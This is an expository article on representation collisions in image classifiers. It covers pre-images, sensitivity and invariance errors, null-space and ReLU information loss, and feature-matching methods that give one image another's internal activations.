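# Representation collisions in image classifiers: giving an image of one class the internal representation of another

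## What it means for two images to share a representation

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers often test classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, including "goose" and "Scottish terrier". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled photographs how to turn pixel values into a score for each class. They label most ordinary photographs correctly, but researchers can construct a picture that people would call a dog and that the network, from some internal stage onwards, processes almost or exactly as it processes a photograph of a goose. Two images form a *collision* when they have different true labels but the network computes the same or nearly the same thing for both. The term comes from computer science, where it means two inputs with the same output.

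### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, enters the network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before it. The *representation* of an image at a given layer is the vector of all the activations that layer computes for the image.

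The last layer produces one number per class. These final scores are the *logits*, so an ImageNet network has 1,000 of them. A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

People read $p_k$ as the network's probability for class $k$, or its confidence in that class. The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$ (the "argmax"). Two images have the same probabilities exactly when their logits are equal or differ by the same constant for every class.

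Only a judge outside the network, which the literature calls the *oracle*, can settle whether the label is correct. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, treat the oracle as a function $o$ that gives every possible input exactly one class. They interpret it as either a human decision-maker or the unknown true input-output function of learning theory. For photographs, the oracle is in practice a person looking at the picture. Human judgment doesn't always give an image exactly one class, since people sometimes disagree and some constructed images look like static and belong to no class.

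In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of a goose step by step until it looked like a particular photograph of a Scottish terrier. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, predicted "goose" with very high confidence at every step. For the final image, the oracle's answer is "dog" and the classifier's is "goose". But the procedure held only the confidence in "goose" steady. It did not constrain the other 999 scores or the activations in the hidden layers, and to say that those also stayed the same would be a much stronger claim.

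### Same activations, same logits, same label

To keep such claims apart, Jacobsen and colleagues use the mathematical notion of a *pre-image*, the set of all inputs that a function maps to the same value. Write $F_i(x)$ for the activations at layer $i$ when the input is $x$, $F(x)$ for the logits, and $D(x)$ for the predicted label. Every input $x$ then has three pre-images:

- the layer pre-image, all images $x^*$ with $F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)$;
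- the logit pre-image, all images $x^*$ with $F(x^*) = F(x)$;
- the argmax pre-image, all images $x^*$ with $D(x^*) = D(x)$.

Each set lies inside the one listed after it:

$$\text{layer} \subset \text{logit} \subset \text{argmax}$$

The paper reverses the second of these signs, which would put the argmax pre-image inside the logit pre-image. But it justifies the ordering by the fact that the classifier is a composition of functions, and that gives the order above. If two images produce identical activations at layer $i$, and the later layers take no other input, those layers must produce the same logits for both. Identical logits have the same largest entry, and hence give the same label. The converses are false, because different activations can lead to the same logits, and very different logits can have their maximum at the same class.

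A match at a hidden layer is the strongest of the three claims, and it is stronger the earlier the layer, because a match at layer 3 entails a match at layer 4 and every later layer. A shared label is by far the weakest. An image is in the argmax pre-image of a goose photograph if its "goose" logit exceeds each of the other 999, whereas to be in the logit pre-image, all 1,000 of its logits must equal the photograph's. An image scored 35 per cent "goose" and 34 per cent "Scottish terrier" shares a label with one scored 99 per cent "goose", though their scores have little else in common.

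Images of different classes often share a predicted label without being constructed to do so. Jacobsen and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 misclassifies 24.7 per cent of the ImageNet validation images, or over 12,000 of 50,000 photographs. Each of these has the same predicted label as photographs of some other class. Ordinary misclassification does not explain collisions in the logits or in a hidden layer.

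The nesting holds strictly only for exact equality. Many of the methods produce activations that are close but not identical to the ones they copy, and later layers can shrink or enlarge the small remaining gap. When the match at a hidden layer is approximate, one therefore has to check the logits and the label separately.

### One image, two errors

A classifier should give the same label to many different images, such as two photographs of geese, or a photograph and a slightly shifted copy of it. It does no harm if these images also share a representation. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change to an image a *nuisance* perturbation if the oracle's label stays the same, and a *semantic* perturbation if the label changes. A perfect classifier would change its answer under every semantic perturbation and no nuisance perturbation. A classifier can therefore fail either by changing its answer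 under a nuisance perturbation or by keeping the same answer under a semantic one.

In a *sensitivity error*, the network's prediction changes though the true label does not. The familiar adversarial example is an error of this kind. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog makes the network switch to another class, though people see no difference. In an *invariance error*, the true label changes but the network's prediction stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call the two "perturbation-based" and "invariance-based" adversarial examples. Their definition of an invariance-based example covers all three levels, so the predicted label, the logits or the activations of a hidden layer may stay the same.

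Most work on adversarial examples has dealt with sensitivity errors, and so has the best-known defence, adversarial training. For each training image, an algorithm looks for the small perturbation that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to give the perturbed image the original label. The network trains on these images instead of the clean ones or alongside them. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial training more loosely, as any defence that puts adversarial examples into the training set.

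The two kinds of error look like opposites, but a single image can be an instance of both. Jacobsen and colleagues show this with a pair of conditions on one constructed image $x^*$:

$$x^* = x_1 + \Delta x_1, \qquad D(x^*) \neq D(x_1), \qquad o(x^*) = o(x_1)$$

$$x^* = x_2 + \Delta x_2, \qquad D(x^*) = D(x_2), \qquad o(x^*) \neq o(x_2)$$

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be ordinary photographs of a terrier and a goose, and let $x^*$ be a picture that looks like the terrier but that the network labels "goose". From $x_1$ to $x^*$, the network's label changes from "dog" to "goose" while the oracle's stays "dog", so $x^*$ is a sensitivity error. From $x_2$ to $x^*$, the oracle's label changes from "goose" to "dog" while the network's stays "goose", so $x^*$ is also an invariance error. Jacobsen and colleagues call this switch of starting point the *change of reference*.

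This requires the network to have labelled the terrier photograph correctly to begin with. If it already classified the terrier as a goose, the first line fails, though the second can still hold. We also cannot require both changes to be small, because $\Delta x_1$ can be too faint to see but $\Delta x_2$ has to turn a goose into a dog. Research on small perturbations considers only images close to $x_1$, so it misses the second description.

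An image of this kind therefore does not by itself show whether the network is too sensitive or too invariant, because nothing in the equations makes the terrier or the goose the correct starting point. The network seems too sensitive relative to the terrier, since an invisible change altered the representation so much, and too invariant relative to the goose, since an enormous change did not alter it at all.

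### Which image is the "source"

In every construction that combines two images, the result looks like one of them, the *appearance image*, and therefore keeps that image's true label. It copies the representation or output of the other, the *representation image*. In the example above, the terrier is the appearance image and the goose is the representation image.

The papers don't use the same terms for these roles, and "source" has opposite meanings in two of them. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, call the appearance image the source and the representation image the guide. Balasubramanian and colleagues use "source" for the goose, their representation image. In both papers the procedure starts from the source, but Sabour and colleagues change its pixels only slightly and change what the network computes, whereas Balasubramanian and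 colleagues change its pixels a lot and keep the network's confidence the same. The meaning of "target" also varies. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, use it for the representation image, as does *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019), but Balasubramanian and colleagues use it for the terrier, their appearance image.

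| Work | Its word for the appearance image | Its word for the representation image |
|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | source | guide |
| Jacobsen and colleagues | the image that supplies the "nuisances" | source |
| *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* | source | target |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | target | source |
| Salman and colleagues | initial input | target |

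The "nuisances" of Jacobsen and colleagues are the part of their network's output that the classifier does not read when it picks a label.

### Constructions from 2015 to 2026

In November 2015, Sabour and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on feature matching, a method that adjusts the appearance image by numerical optimization until its activations at a chosen layer are close to those of the representation image. They called the results "feature adversaries" to distinguish them from "label adversaries", which are made only to produce a wrong label. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues replaced the optimization with an exact calculation. They built a fully invertible network, whose input can be computed from its full output. They then combined the logits of one image with the rest of the output of another, and computed the input that gives this combined output.

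A separate line of work grew out of the study of perception. *MAME* (2025) defines metamers as physically different stimuli that a given system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. The classic example is two mixtures of light that people see as the same colour. Feather and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in papers from 2019 and 2023. According to *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), they optimized a synthetic input to match the activations of a "reference" sample at one layer, then asked people to classify the synthetic input. The reference is the representation image here, and no second image determines what the synthetic input looks like.

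In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues, whose work Balasubramanian and colleagues summarise, produced invariance errors by altering handwritten digits. The changes stayed within the limit for which a defence guaranteed that the classifier's answer would stay the same. Level Set Traversal, the algorithm used in the goose and terrier example, followed in October 2023.

From 2024, much of the work moved to encoders, networks that pass their representation (often called an embedding) to other programs instead of choosing a label. In January 2024, Salman and colleagues applied feature matching to vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches. In July, *Unaligning Everything* (2024) applied it to models that embed text and images in a common space, and *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) later applied it to medical images. *Stretching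 Beyond the Obvious* (2025) instead used Stretch-and-Squeeze, a gradient-free algorithm that tries to move an image as far as possible from a reference image while preserving the activation of a single unit.

Three more constructions date from 2026. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (May) aims to give a harmless input the encoder representation of a chosen "threat image", its name for the representation image, while limiting how far the pixels move. *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back* (July) disguises an input by altering only the components that the network ignores. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (October) starts from an "initial canvas", the appearance image, and edits a small fraction of its values until the encoder matches it to a chosen target, which may be another image, an average over a whole class of images, or a line of text.

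## Why collisions exist: fewer outputs than pixels, and directions the network ignores

An ImageNet network turns 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 logits. Holding the logits fixed therefore places 1,000 conditions on 150,528 unknowns. How much freedom remains near a given photograph depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that records how much each logit changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Wherever the Jacobian has full rank, meaning that its 1,000 rows are linearly independent, the nearby images with the same logits form a surface of

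$$150{,}528 - 1{,}000 = 149{,}528$$

dimensions. If we fix only the probabilities, we gain one more dimension, since all the logits can then rise together. If we fix only the predicted label, all 150,528 dimensions remain, since a small enough change in any direction leaves the largest logit in first place.

For digital images, a cruder argument needs only counting. With 256 levels per pixel value, there are $256^{150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224}$ possible images, but a thousand logits stored as 32-bit numbers can take at most $2^{32{,}000}$ values. So on average, more than $2^{1{,}170{,}000}$ images share each attainable set of logits, however the network is trained.

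Distinct images with identical logits are therefore certain to exist. A collision also requires the images to have different true labels, which having fewer outputs than pixels does not guarantee. A perfect classifier would have just as few outputs, but all images with the same logits would belong to the same class. Based on the number of outputs and pixels alone, every image that shares its logits with a goose photograph could be another goose or static. We still have to explain why some of them look like a natural photograph of a terrier.

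The counting argument also can't explain any collisions at early hidden layers, which often compute more numbers than they receive. The first layer of ResNet-50, for example, produces 802,816 activations from 150,528 inputs.

### The linear case, worked out

Suppose the whole network were one matrix $W$ with $k$ linearly independent rows and $d$ columns, so that $f(x) = Wx$. The *null space* of $W$ contains every change $v$ with $Wv = 0$, which leaves the output the same. The *row space* contains every weighted sum of the rows of $W$. The two spaces are perpendicular, and each image splits in exactly one way into a null-space part and a row-space part, which alone determines the output. The matrix $P = W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W$ extracts the row-space part, and $I - P$ extracts the null-space part.

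Let $a$ be the appearance image and $r$ the representation image. Of all the images with the same output as $r$, the one closest to $a$ is

$$x^* = a + P(r - a) = r + (I - P)(a - r)$$

Since $WP = W$, multiplying the first expression by $W$ gives $Wa + W(r - a) = Wr$, so $x^*$ is a solution. Any other solution differs from $x^*$ by a null-space vector. This vector is perpendicular to $P(r-a)$, so adding it increases the distance from $a$.

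Both expressions describe the same image, and they correspond to the two descriptions of a collision in the previous section. We can add the row-space part of the difference to the terrier, which changes its output to the goose's, or add the null-space part to the goose, which leaves its output unchanged. Either expression expands to $x^* = Pr + (I-P)a$, the sum of the goose's row-space part and the terrier's null-space part.

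How far $x^*$ lies from the terrier depends on how much of the difference between the photographs falls in the row space. If the entries of $W$ are independent random draws from a normal distribution, the row space points in no preferred direction, and on average it captures a share $k/d$ of the squared length of any fixed vector. Hence

$$\|x^* - a\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}\;\|r - a\|$$

For $k = 1{,}000$ and $d = 150{,}528$, the change is about 8 per cent of the distance between the two photographs. For a hidden layer of 4,096 units and a 227 by 227 pixel image, which has 154,587 values, it is about 16 per cent. If the root mean square difference between the two photographs is 80 grey levels out of 255, the terrier photograph has to change by about 6.5 levels per value to match the goose's 1,000 outputs, and by about 13 levels to match its 4,096 hidden-unit values. A change of that size,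 spread over the picture like noise, would look like faint grain.

These figures are for a random matrix and do not predict what happens in a trained network, but they illustrate why a collision can look natural. The terrier photograph was natural to begin with, and matching the goose's output changes only a small part of it.

Having few outputs doesn't guarantee that $x^*$ will still look like the terrier. Suppose $W$ divides the photograph into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and averages each colour in each square. It has only 588 outputs, but neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so these averages capture much of what distinguishes one photograph from another. The image $x^*$ would have the goose's colours and coarse layout with the terrier's fine detail on top, and from across a room it would look like the goose. For $x^*$ to look like the terrier, the outputs must also depend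 on directions that contribute little to how photographs look.

In a real network, the Jacobian changes from image to image, so a single projection does not reach the goal. The methods in later sections therefore take many small steps. However, Sabour and colleagues also found collisions in untrained networks, so random weights are less artificial than they may seem.

### Accurate classifiers that ignore what decides the label

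Even after training, a classifier can ignore a feature that matters to the true label. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which each data point has three features. The oracle decides the class from the first and second, but on the training points the first and third separate the classes equally well. A classifier that uses the first and third gets every training point right, so nothing in the training data penalises it for leaving out the second. The paper calls the third feature "unnecessary" and the second "missing". Changing the third feature can therefore produce a sensitivity error, and changing the second can produce an invariance error.

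Researchers have used a task with exact geometry from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). The data are random points on two spheres with the same centre and different radii, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on. The length of a point's vector determines its true label, and every coordinate contributes to that length.

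Jacobsen and colleagues consider a classifier that leaves out the last of the $d$ coordinates. It measures the length of the others and compares it with the midpoint between the radii $R_1$ and $R_2$:

$$D(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(\|x_{1,\dots,d-1}\| - \frac{R_1 + R_2}{2}\right)$$

Take 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10, the values that they use for an invertible network in the same paper. On the inner sphere the squares of the coordinates add up to 1, so the last coordinate typically contributes about 0.01 and the first 99 contribute 0.99. To put the point on the outer sphere, where the squares must add up to 100, we leave the first 99 alone and set the last to

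$$x_{100} = \sqrt{100 - 0.99} \approx 9.95$$

The length that the classifier measures is still $\sqrt{0.99} \approx 0.995$, far below the threshold of 5.5, and its answer remains "inner sphere".

Random testing would almost certainly not reveal the fault. A coordinate of a random point on the outer sphere is typically about 1 in size. The classifier would get such a point wrong only if the last coordinate accounted for about 70 per cent of the squared length, which has a probability of roughly $2 \times 10^{-27}$. Jacobsen and colleagues tested the rule on millions of sampled points and report that it can reach perfect accuracy. When they changed the last coordinate to move every inner point to the outer sphere, accuracy fell to chance.

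In that example the authors chose by hand which coordinate the classifier would ignore. Tang and colleagues trained a network that had to ignore some directions because it was too narrow. Its hidden layer computes $h$ weighted sums of the $n$ inputs and squares each one, and the output depends on the total of the squares. Gilmer and colleagues, who introduced this "quadratic network", show that if we rotate the coordinates suitably, from $x$ to $z$, its output has the form

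$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

When a network has fewer hidden units ($h$) than inputs ($n$), at least $n - h$ of the coefficients $\alpha_i$ are zero. Tang and colleagues used 100 inputs, 90 hidden units and spheres of radius 0.8 and 1.0. After training on 64 million random points, the network had an error rate below $10^{-4}$ on 100,000 new points, even though it ignored ten of the rotated coordinates.

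To move a point from the inner to the outer sphere, they set each of the ten ignored coordinates to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.8^2}{10}} \approx 0.19$$

and rotate back. This formula is exact only if the ten coordinates start at zero, so that the other ninety already account for the full squared length of 0.64. At a typical point the ten hold about a tenth of it, 0.064, and overwriting them removes that amount. The ninety then hold 0.576, and the result has a length of $\sqrt{0.576 + 0.36} \approx 0.97$, which lies between the two spheres. The right value for a typical point is

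$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.576}{10}} \approx 0.206$$

The slip doesn't affect the argument, because some suitable value exists for every starting point and the network's output does not depend on it.

Gilmer and colleagues asked how much of the input a classifier could ignore and still be accurate. They considered a rule that adds up the squares of the first $k$ coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. This works in many dimensions because each coordinate of a random point holds about the same share of the squared length, so a large sample of them gives a good estimate of the total. For 2,000 dimensions and radii of 1 and 1.3, they estimate that the rule could ignore 62 per cent of the coordinates with an error rate of $10^{-14}$. That error rate seems too optimistic, since putting $k = 760$ into their own approximation gives about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, which is still far too small for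 ordinary testing to detect.

They also trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on the 2,000-dimensional spheres. Its estimated error rates were $10^{-21}$ on the inner sphere and $10^{-9}$ on the outer, though it could use at most half of its input directions. Jacobsen and colleagues later cited the work as evidence that networks learn to ignore up to 60 per cent of the meaningful dimensions. This is a loose paraphrase, since the 62 per cent figure comes from an untrained rule, and the trained network ignored half of its input directions because its hidden layer was too small.

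The spheres are an extreme case of redundancy because every coordinate carries the same kind of evidence about the label. Photographs are also redundant, but less uniformly. A terrier's ears, fur and outline usually occur together, so a network could classify terriers well from only some of them. Gilmer and colleagues suggest only that the principle "may carry over to image datasets", and their experiments on spheres can't establish that it does.

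### Hiding a digit in the null space

The linear derivation also applies to a nonlinear network if its first layer begins with a matrix multiplication that loses information. The rest of the network receives only $W_1 x$, so changing the input by a vector in the null space of $W_1$ has no effect on it. *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography* (Li and Short, 2024) uses this fact to hide one image inside another.

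Li and Short's main experiment uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and 10 outputs, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Since $W_1$ has 32 rows, its null space has 752 dimensions, or 96 per cent of the input dimensions. They find it with a singular value decomposition, which gives a set of perpendicular input directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each one. The directions with a factor of zero span the null space.

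They then take a "cover image" $C$, which is the appearance image, and a "hidden image" $H$, which is the representation image. They keep the null-space part of the cover, $\hat{C}$, and the row-space part of the hidden image, $H_\perp$, and add the two with weights that keep the pixel values within the permitted range:

$$S = 0.2\,H_\perp + \alpha_2 \hat{C}$$

Apart from the weights, this is the image $x^*$ of the linear case. The paper's derivation equates the network's output for $S$ with its output for the cover's term, but this should be the hidden image's term, because the cover contributes nothing to $W_1 S$. Since $W_1 S = 0.2\,W_1 H$, $S$ has exactly the same first-layer activations as the hidden digit dimmed to a fifth of its strength, rather than the original digit. To ensure the network recognised dimmed digits, Li and Short trained it on copies scaled by 0.2 as well as on the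 originals, and it classified about 99.8 per cent of each set correctly.

One picture looks like a slightly noisy 7, but the network classifies it as a 2 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Another looks like a 3 and is classified as a 5, also with 99.9 per cent confidence. The same method worked on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, though sometimes with lower confidence. The network classified a picture that looked like trousers and hid a dimmed shirt as "shirt" with 86.4 per cent confidence. When Li and Short gave the network the dimmed shirt alone, the result was the same 86.4 per cent, with most of the remainder on "T-shirt/top". The trousers had no effect on the confidence, which was lower because dimming the shirt had blurred out its collar and buttons.

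The results about the network follow from algebra, so a few examples are enough. The claim about what people see rests on pictures that Li and Short selected, and they report no test with observers. They also argue that adversarial training cannot remove the weakness because the architecture creates it. They are right about the size of the null space. Training can change which directions the first layer ignores, but a layer with 32 units always ignores at least 752 of them.

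Most image classifiers begin with convolutions rather than such a narrow layer. Convolutions slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and compute one number at each position. Li and Short show that if a kernel's output is as large as its input, the null space almost always contains only zero. A 3 by 3 kernel that stops at the edges of a 28 by 28 image produces 26 by 26 numbers, which leaves a null space of $784 - 676 = 108$ dimensions. But a layer usually has many kernels, and a change to the image leaves the layer's output the same only if it lies in the null space of all of them. With six kernels there are 4,056 outputs for 784 pixels, so a shared null space is unlikely and exact collisions in such networks need a different source.

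### What a ReLU layer throws away

Most image classifiers, including ResNet-50, pass the weighted sums in their hidden layers through the ReLU function, $\max(t, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit that computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$ outputs zero whenever $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$, so we can't tell from that output how much larger $x_2$ is.

Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, work out the pre-image of such a layer exactly. Let the layer compute $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b)$, and let $a_i$ be the row of weights for unit $i$. An input $x$ belongs to the pre-image of $y$ if

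$$a_i \cdot x + b_i = y_i \;\text{ for every unit with } y_i > 0, \qquad a_i \cdot x + b_i \le 0 \;\text{ for every unit with } y_i = 0$$

Each active unit contributes an equation, while each inactive unit contributes only an inequality, which sets a boundary on the input. If the active units supply as many independent equations as there are pixels, the pre-image is a single image. With fewer equations, some directions leave all the active units unchanged, and we can move along them until an inactive unit switches on. If every such direction eventually switches one on, the pre-image is a bounded region. Otherwise it extends without limit, although in practice the permitted range of pixel values limits it. The inequalities could also confine the input to a single point, but only if many boundaries met there, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely unless someone designs for it.

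A layer can therefore have more units than there are pixels and still lose information. Behrmann and colleagues trained an MNIST network whose first layer has 3,500 units for 784 pixels. For each test image, they counted the active units and checked whether the pre-image was bounded. Assuming the equations were independent, images with 784 or more active units had a pre-image of one point. Images with between 723 and 784 active units had bounded pre-images in some cases and unbounded ones in others, and all images with fewer than 723 had unbounded pre-images. The layer thus loses more information about some images than about others. In their first trials, the researchers found bounded pre-images only where so many equations held that any permitted change was imperceptible, so these pre-images were of little use for making collisions.

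*Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that a ReLU layer needs at least twice as many outputs as inputs to lose no information about any input. The reason is easiest to see in a layer with no constant terms $b_i$, where a unit that is active for an input $x$ is inactive for $-x$. Identifying $x$ and $-x$ therefore takes two separate sets of units, each at least as large as the number of values in the input. Twice the width isn't always enough, though. The layer of 3,500 units is more than four times as wide as its input and still gives many digits unbounded pre-images. According to *Injectivity of ReLU layers* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2024), whether a layer loses information depends on its weights, its constant terms and the set of possible inputs, and mathematicians have not fully solved the problem. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) studies the harder question of how wide each successive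 layer must be for a whole network to lose nothing.

Behrmann and colleagues used the equations and inequalities to construct collisions at the very first layer. This time the MNIST network had ten hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. The first layer thus supplied at most 100 equations for 784 pixels, which left at least 684 directions free. They searched the test images for those with the fewest active units and took, for example, a 3 as the representation image $x^*$. They then chose an appearance image $c$ from another class and solved

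$$\max_x \; c \cdot x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax^* + b), \quad 0 \le x_j \le 1$$

The constraints keep the solution in the pre-image of the 3, and the objective rewards bright pixels wherever $c$ has them. The constraints are linear equations and inequalities, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves without gradient descent. The solutions resembled a 6 and a 4, and each had exactly the same first-layer activations as the 3, and so the same activations in every later layer. The 3 was a favourable case because the authors picked images that activated few units.

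Subsampling, in which a layer reduces the resolution, also discards information. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the others can take any value below it without changing the output. A strided convolution skips positions and so computes fewer outputs. Behrmann and colleagues measured the effect in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images. A ReLU network acts as a single matrix near any image, and the singular values of that matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small changes in a set of perpendicular directions. In the wider of their two networks, the number of non-zero singular values fell sharply at the sixth layer, which combined a strided convolution with ReLU. A small enough change to the image in any direction whose singular value was zero had no effect on that layer's output.

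Over the first five layers of the same network, the largest singular values grew while the small ones shrank, so the network amplified changes in some directions and almost erased them in others. Replacing ReLU with a function that never maps two numbers to the same value does not remove this problem. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, but Behrmann and colleagues point out that this only replaces exact invariance with a very weak response. A large change to the image along a weak direction then leaves the activations almost the same.

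## Matching hidden features by gradient descent

When a single matrix loses the information, linear algebra gives the collision in one step. A deep convolutional network offers no such shortcut, so one has to search for the image. Sabour and colleagues wrote the search as a minimisation problem. Let $a$ be the appearance image, $r$ the representation image, and $F_k(x)$ the activations of an image $x$ at layer $k$. They looked for the $x$ that solves

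$$\min_x \; \|F_k(x) - F_k(r)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x_j - a_j| \le \delta \;\text{ for every pixel value } j$$

The method minimises the squared Euclidean distance between the activations of $x$ and those of $r$, which is zero only when $x$ lies in the layer pre-image of $r$. The constraint keeps $x$ looking like $a$ by limiting the change in each pixel value to $\delta$ levels. Sabour and colleagues usually set $\delta$ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 4 per cent of the range. No class label appears in the problem because, as Wiyatno and colleagues note, the method needs a target image and a layer instead of a target label.

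Limiting the total squared change instead would let the search concentrate all the change in a few pixels and leave visible spots. Sabour and colleagues considered the per-pixel limit the better guide to what people notice, though they conceded that measures such as SSIM, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, match human vision more closely. They used one value of $\delta$ for all images and raised it only when matching layers near the input.

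### One run of the search

Most of their experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. CaffeNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The second fully connected layer, FC7, has 4,096 units, and the last layer computes the logits from them.

Suppose we want the terrier photograph to have the goose's FC7 activations. We pass the goose through the network once and store its 4,096 numbers, which serve as the goal for the whole run. The search starts at the terrier. In each iteration we pass the current image $x$ through the network, subtract the goose's activations, and send the difference backwards through the layers to obtain the gradient

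$$2\,J^\top \big(F_k(x) - F_k(r)\big)$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ at the current image. Each entry of the gradient gives the rate at which the squared mismatch would grow if one pixel value rose. The algorithm then changes the pixels to reduce the mismatch, while the network's weights stay as they are.

Plain gradient descent steps directly against the gradient. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, which also estimates how the gradient changes from place to place and so can choose better steps. A full table of second derivatives for CaffeNet's 154,587 pixel values would have about 24 billion entries. L-BFGS-B avoids this table by estimating these changes from its most recent steps and gradients (the "L" stands for limited memory). The final "B" stands for bounds. The search keeps each pixel value within its own interval, here from 10 levels below the terrier's value to 10 levels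 above it.

We can follow the progress of a run with the distance ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\|F_k(x) - F_k(r)\|}{\|F_k(a) - F_k(r)\|}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and would be 0 for an exact match. When it is below 0.5, the triangle inequality implies that the image's activations are closer to the goose's than to the terrier's. The method produces near-collisions because an exact match isn't guaranteed. The pixel bounds may rule one out, or the search may stop at a point where every small permitted change makes the match worse.

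### The labels that followed

For their first test, Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and matched features at CaffeNet's FC7 layer with $\delta = 10$. The network assigned 95 of the 100 resulting images to the class of the representation image and none to the class of the appearance image, although the search never used labels.

They repeated the test on AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG CNN-S, all trained on ImageNet. They also tested AlexNet trained on Places205, which contains photographs of 205 kinds of scene, and AlexNet trained on those scenes together with 977 ImageNet classes. The networks assigned 97 to 100 per cent of the resulting images to the representation image's class. These percentages are for networks that date from 2012 to 2014.

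The altered images looked like the originals to Sabour and colleagues. Among natural photographs, they reported no case where they could make out the representation image in the result, and they saw little structure in the difference between the original and altered pixels. Larger values of $\delta$ made the distortion visible, but still left no recognisable trace of the representation image. They relied on their own inspection and did not run a test with observers.

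They then tested the images made for each network on the other networks. On average, the other networks misclassified 54 per cent of them, but usually not as the representation image's class. The alteration may not have caused all of these errors, since networks like AlexNet misclassified about four in ten unaltered ImageNet validation photographs. The labels are more informative than the error rate, because other networks should often have labelled the altered terrier a goose if it had become generally goose-like. The match seems instead to depend on the particular weights of the network used in the search.

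### How close the activations came

To measure how closely the activations matched, Sabour and colleagues ran the FC7 search on more than 20,000 image pairs, drawn mostly from ImageNet's training, validation and test sets, with some pictures from Wikipedia for variety. Even with $\delta = 5$, the distance ratio fell below 0.8 in 99.9 per cent of pairs. Loosening the bound brought the activations closer, and so did matching a higher layer. The effect of the layer fits the dimension count in the previous section, since FC7 has 4,096 activations to match and the third convolutional layer, C3, has 64,896.

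Sabour and colleagues also compared the remaining distance with distances between natural photographs, because a ratio alone does not show whether that distance is large for this network. Altered images were much closer to their representation images than a photograph of the representation image's class usually is to its nearest neighbour. In many cases the altered image was the representation image's nearest neighbour. At $\delta = 10$, only 8 per cent of altered images were closer in FC7 to their own appearance image than two photographs of its class are to each other on average.

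They also checked whether the altered image and the representation image had the same natural neighbours. For each, they found the three natural images with the closest activations, leaving out the representation image itself, and counted how many they had in common. To measure how isolated an image is, they ranked it among all the training images of its class by its average distance to its three nearest neighbours. The table gives the results for 100 random pairs per network, with $\delta = 10$ and at most 500 iterations. The last column gives the size of the median difference in rank between the altered image and the representation image, in percentage points.

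| Network and layer | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared | Median difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, FC7 | 71% | 95% | 5.98 |
| AlexNet, FC7 | 72% | 97% | 5.64 |
| GoogLeNet, last pooling layer | 87% | 100% | 1.94 |
| VGG CNN-S, FC7 | 84% | 100% | 3.34 |
| AlexNet trained on Places205, FC7 | 91% | 100% | 1.24 |
| AlexNet trained on Places205 and ImageNet, FC7 | 85% | 100% | 1.25 |

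The medians hide some poor matches. In the worst CaffeNet pair, the two ranks lay almost 65 points apart.

### Do the activations look natural?

In a 4,096-dimensional space, a point can lie close to the goose's activations but in a region where no natural photograph's activations fall. A detector could then identify the altered images from their activations alone. Sabour and colleagues ran two tests for this at FC7 and at P5, the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer.

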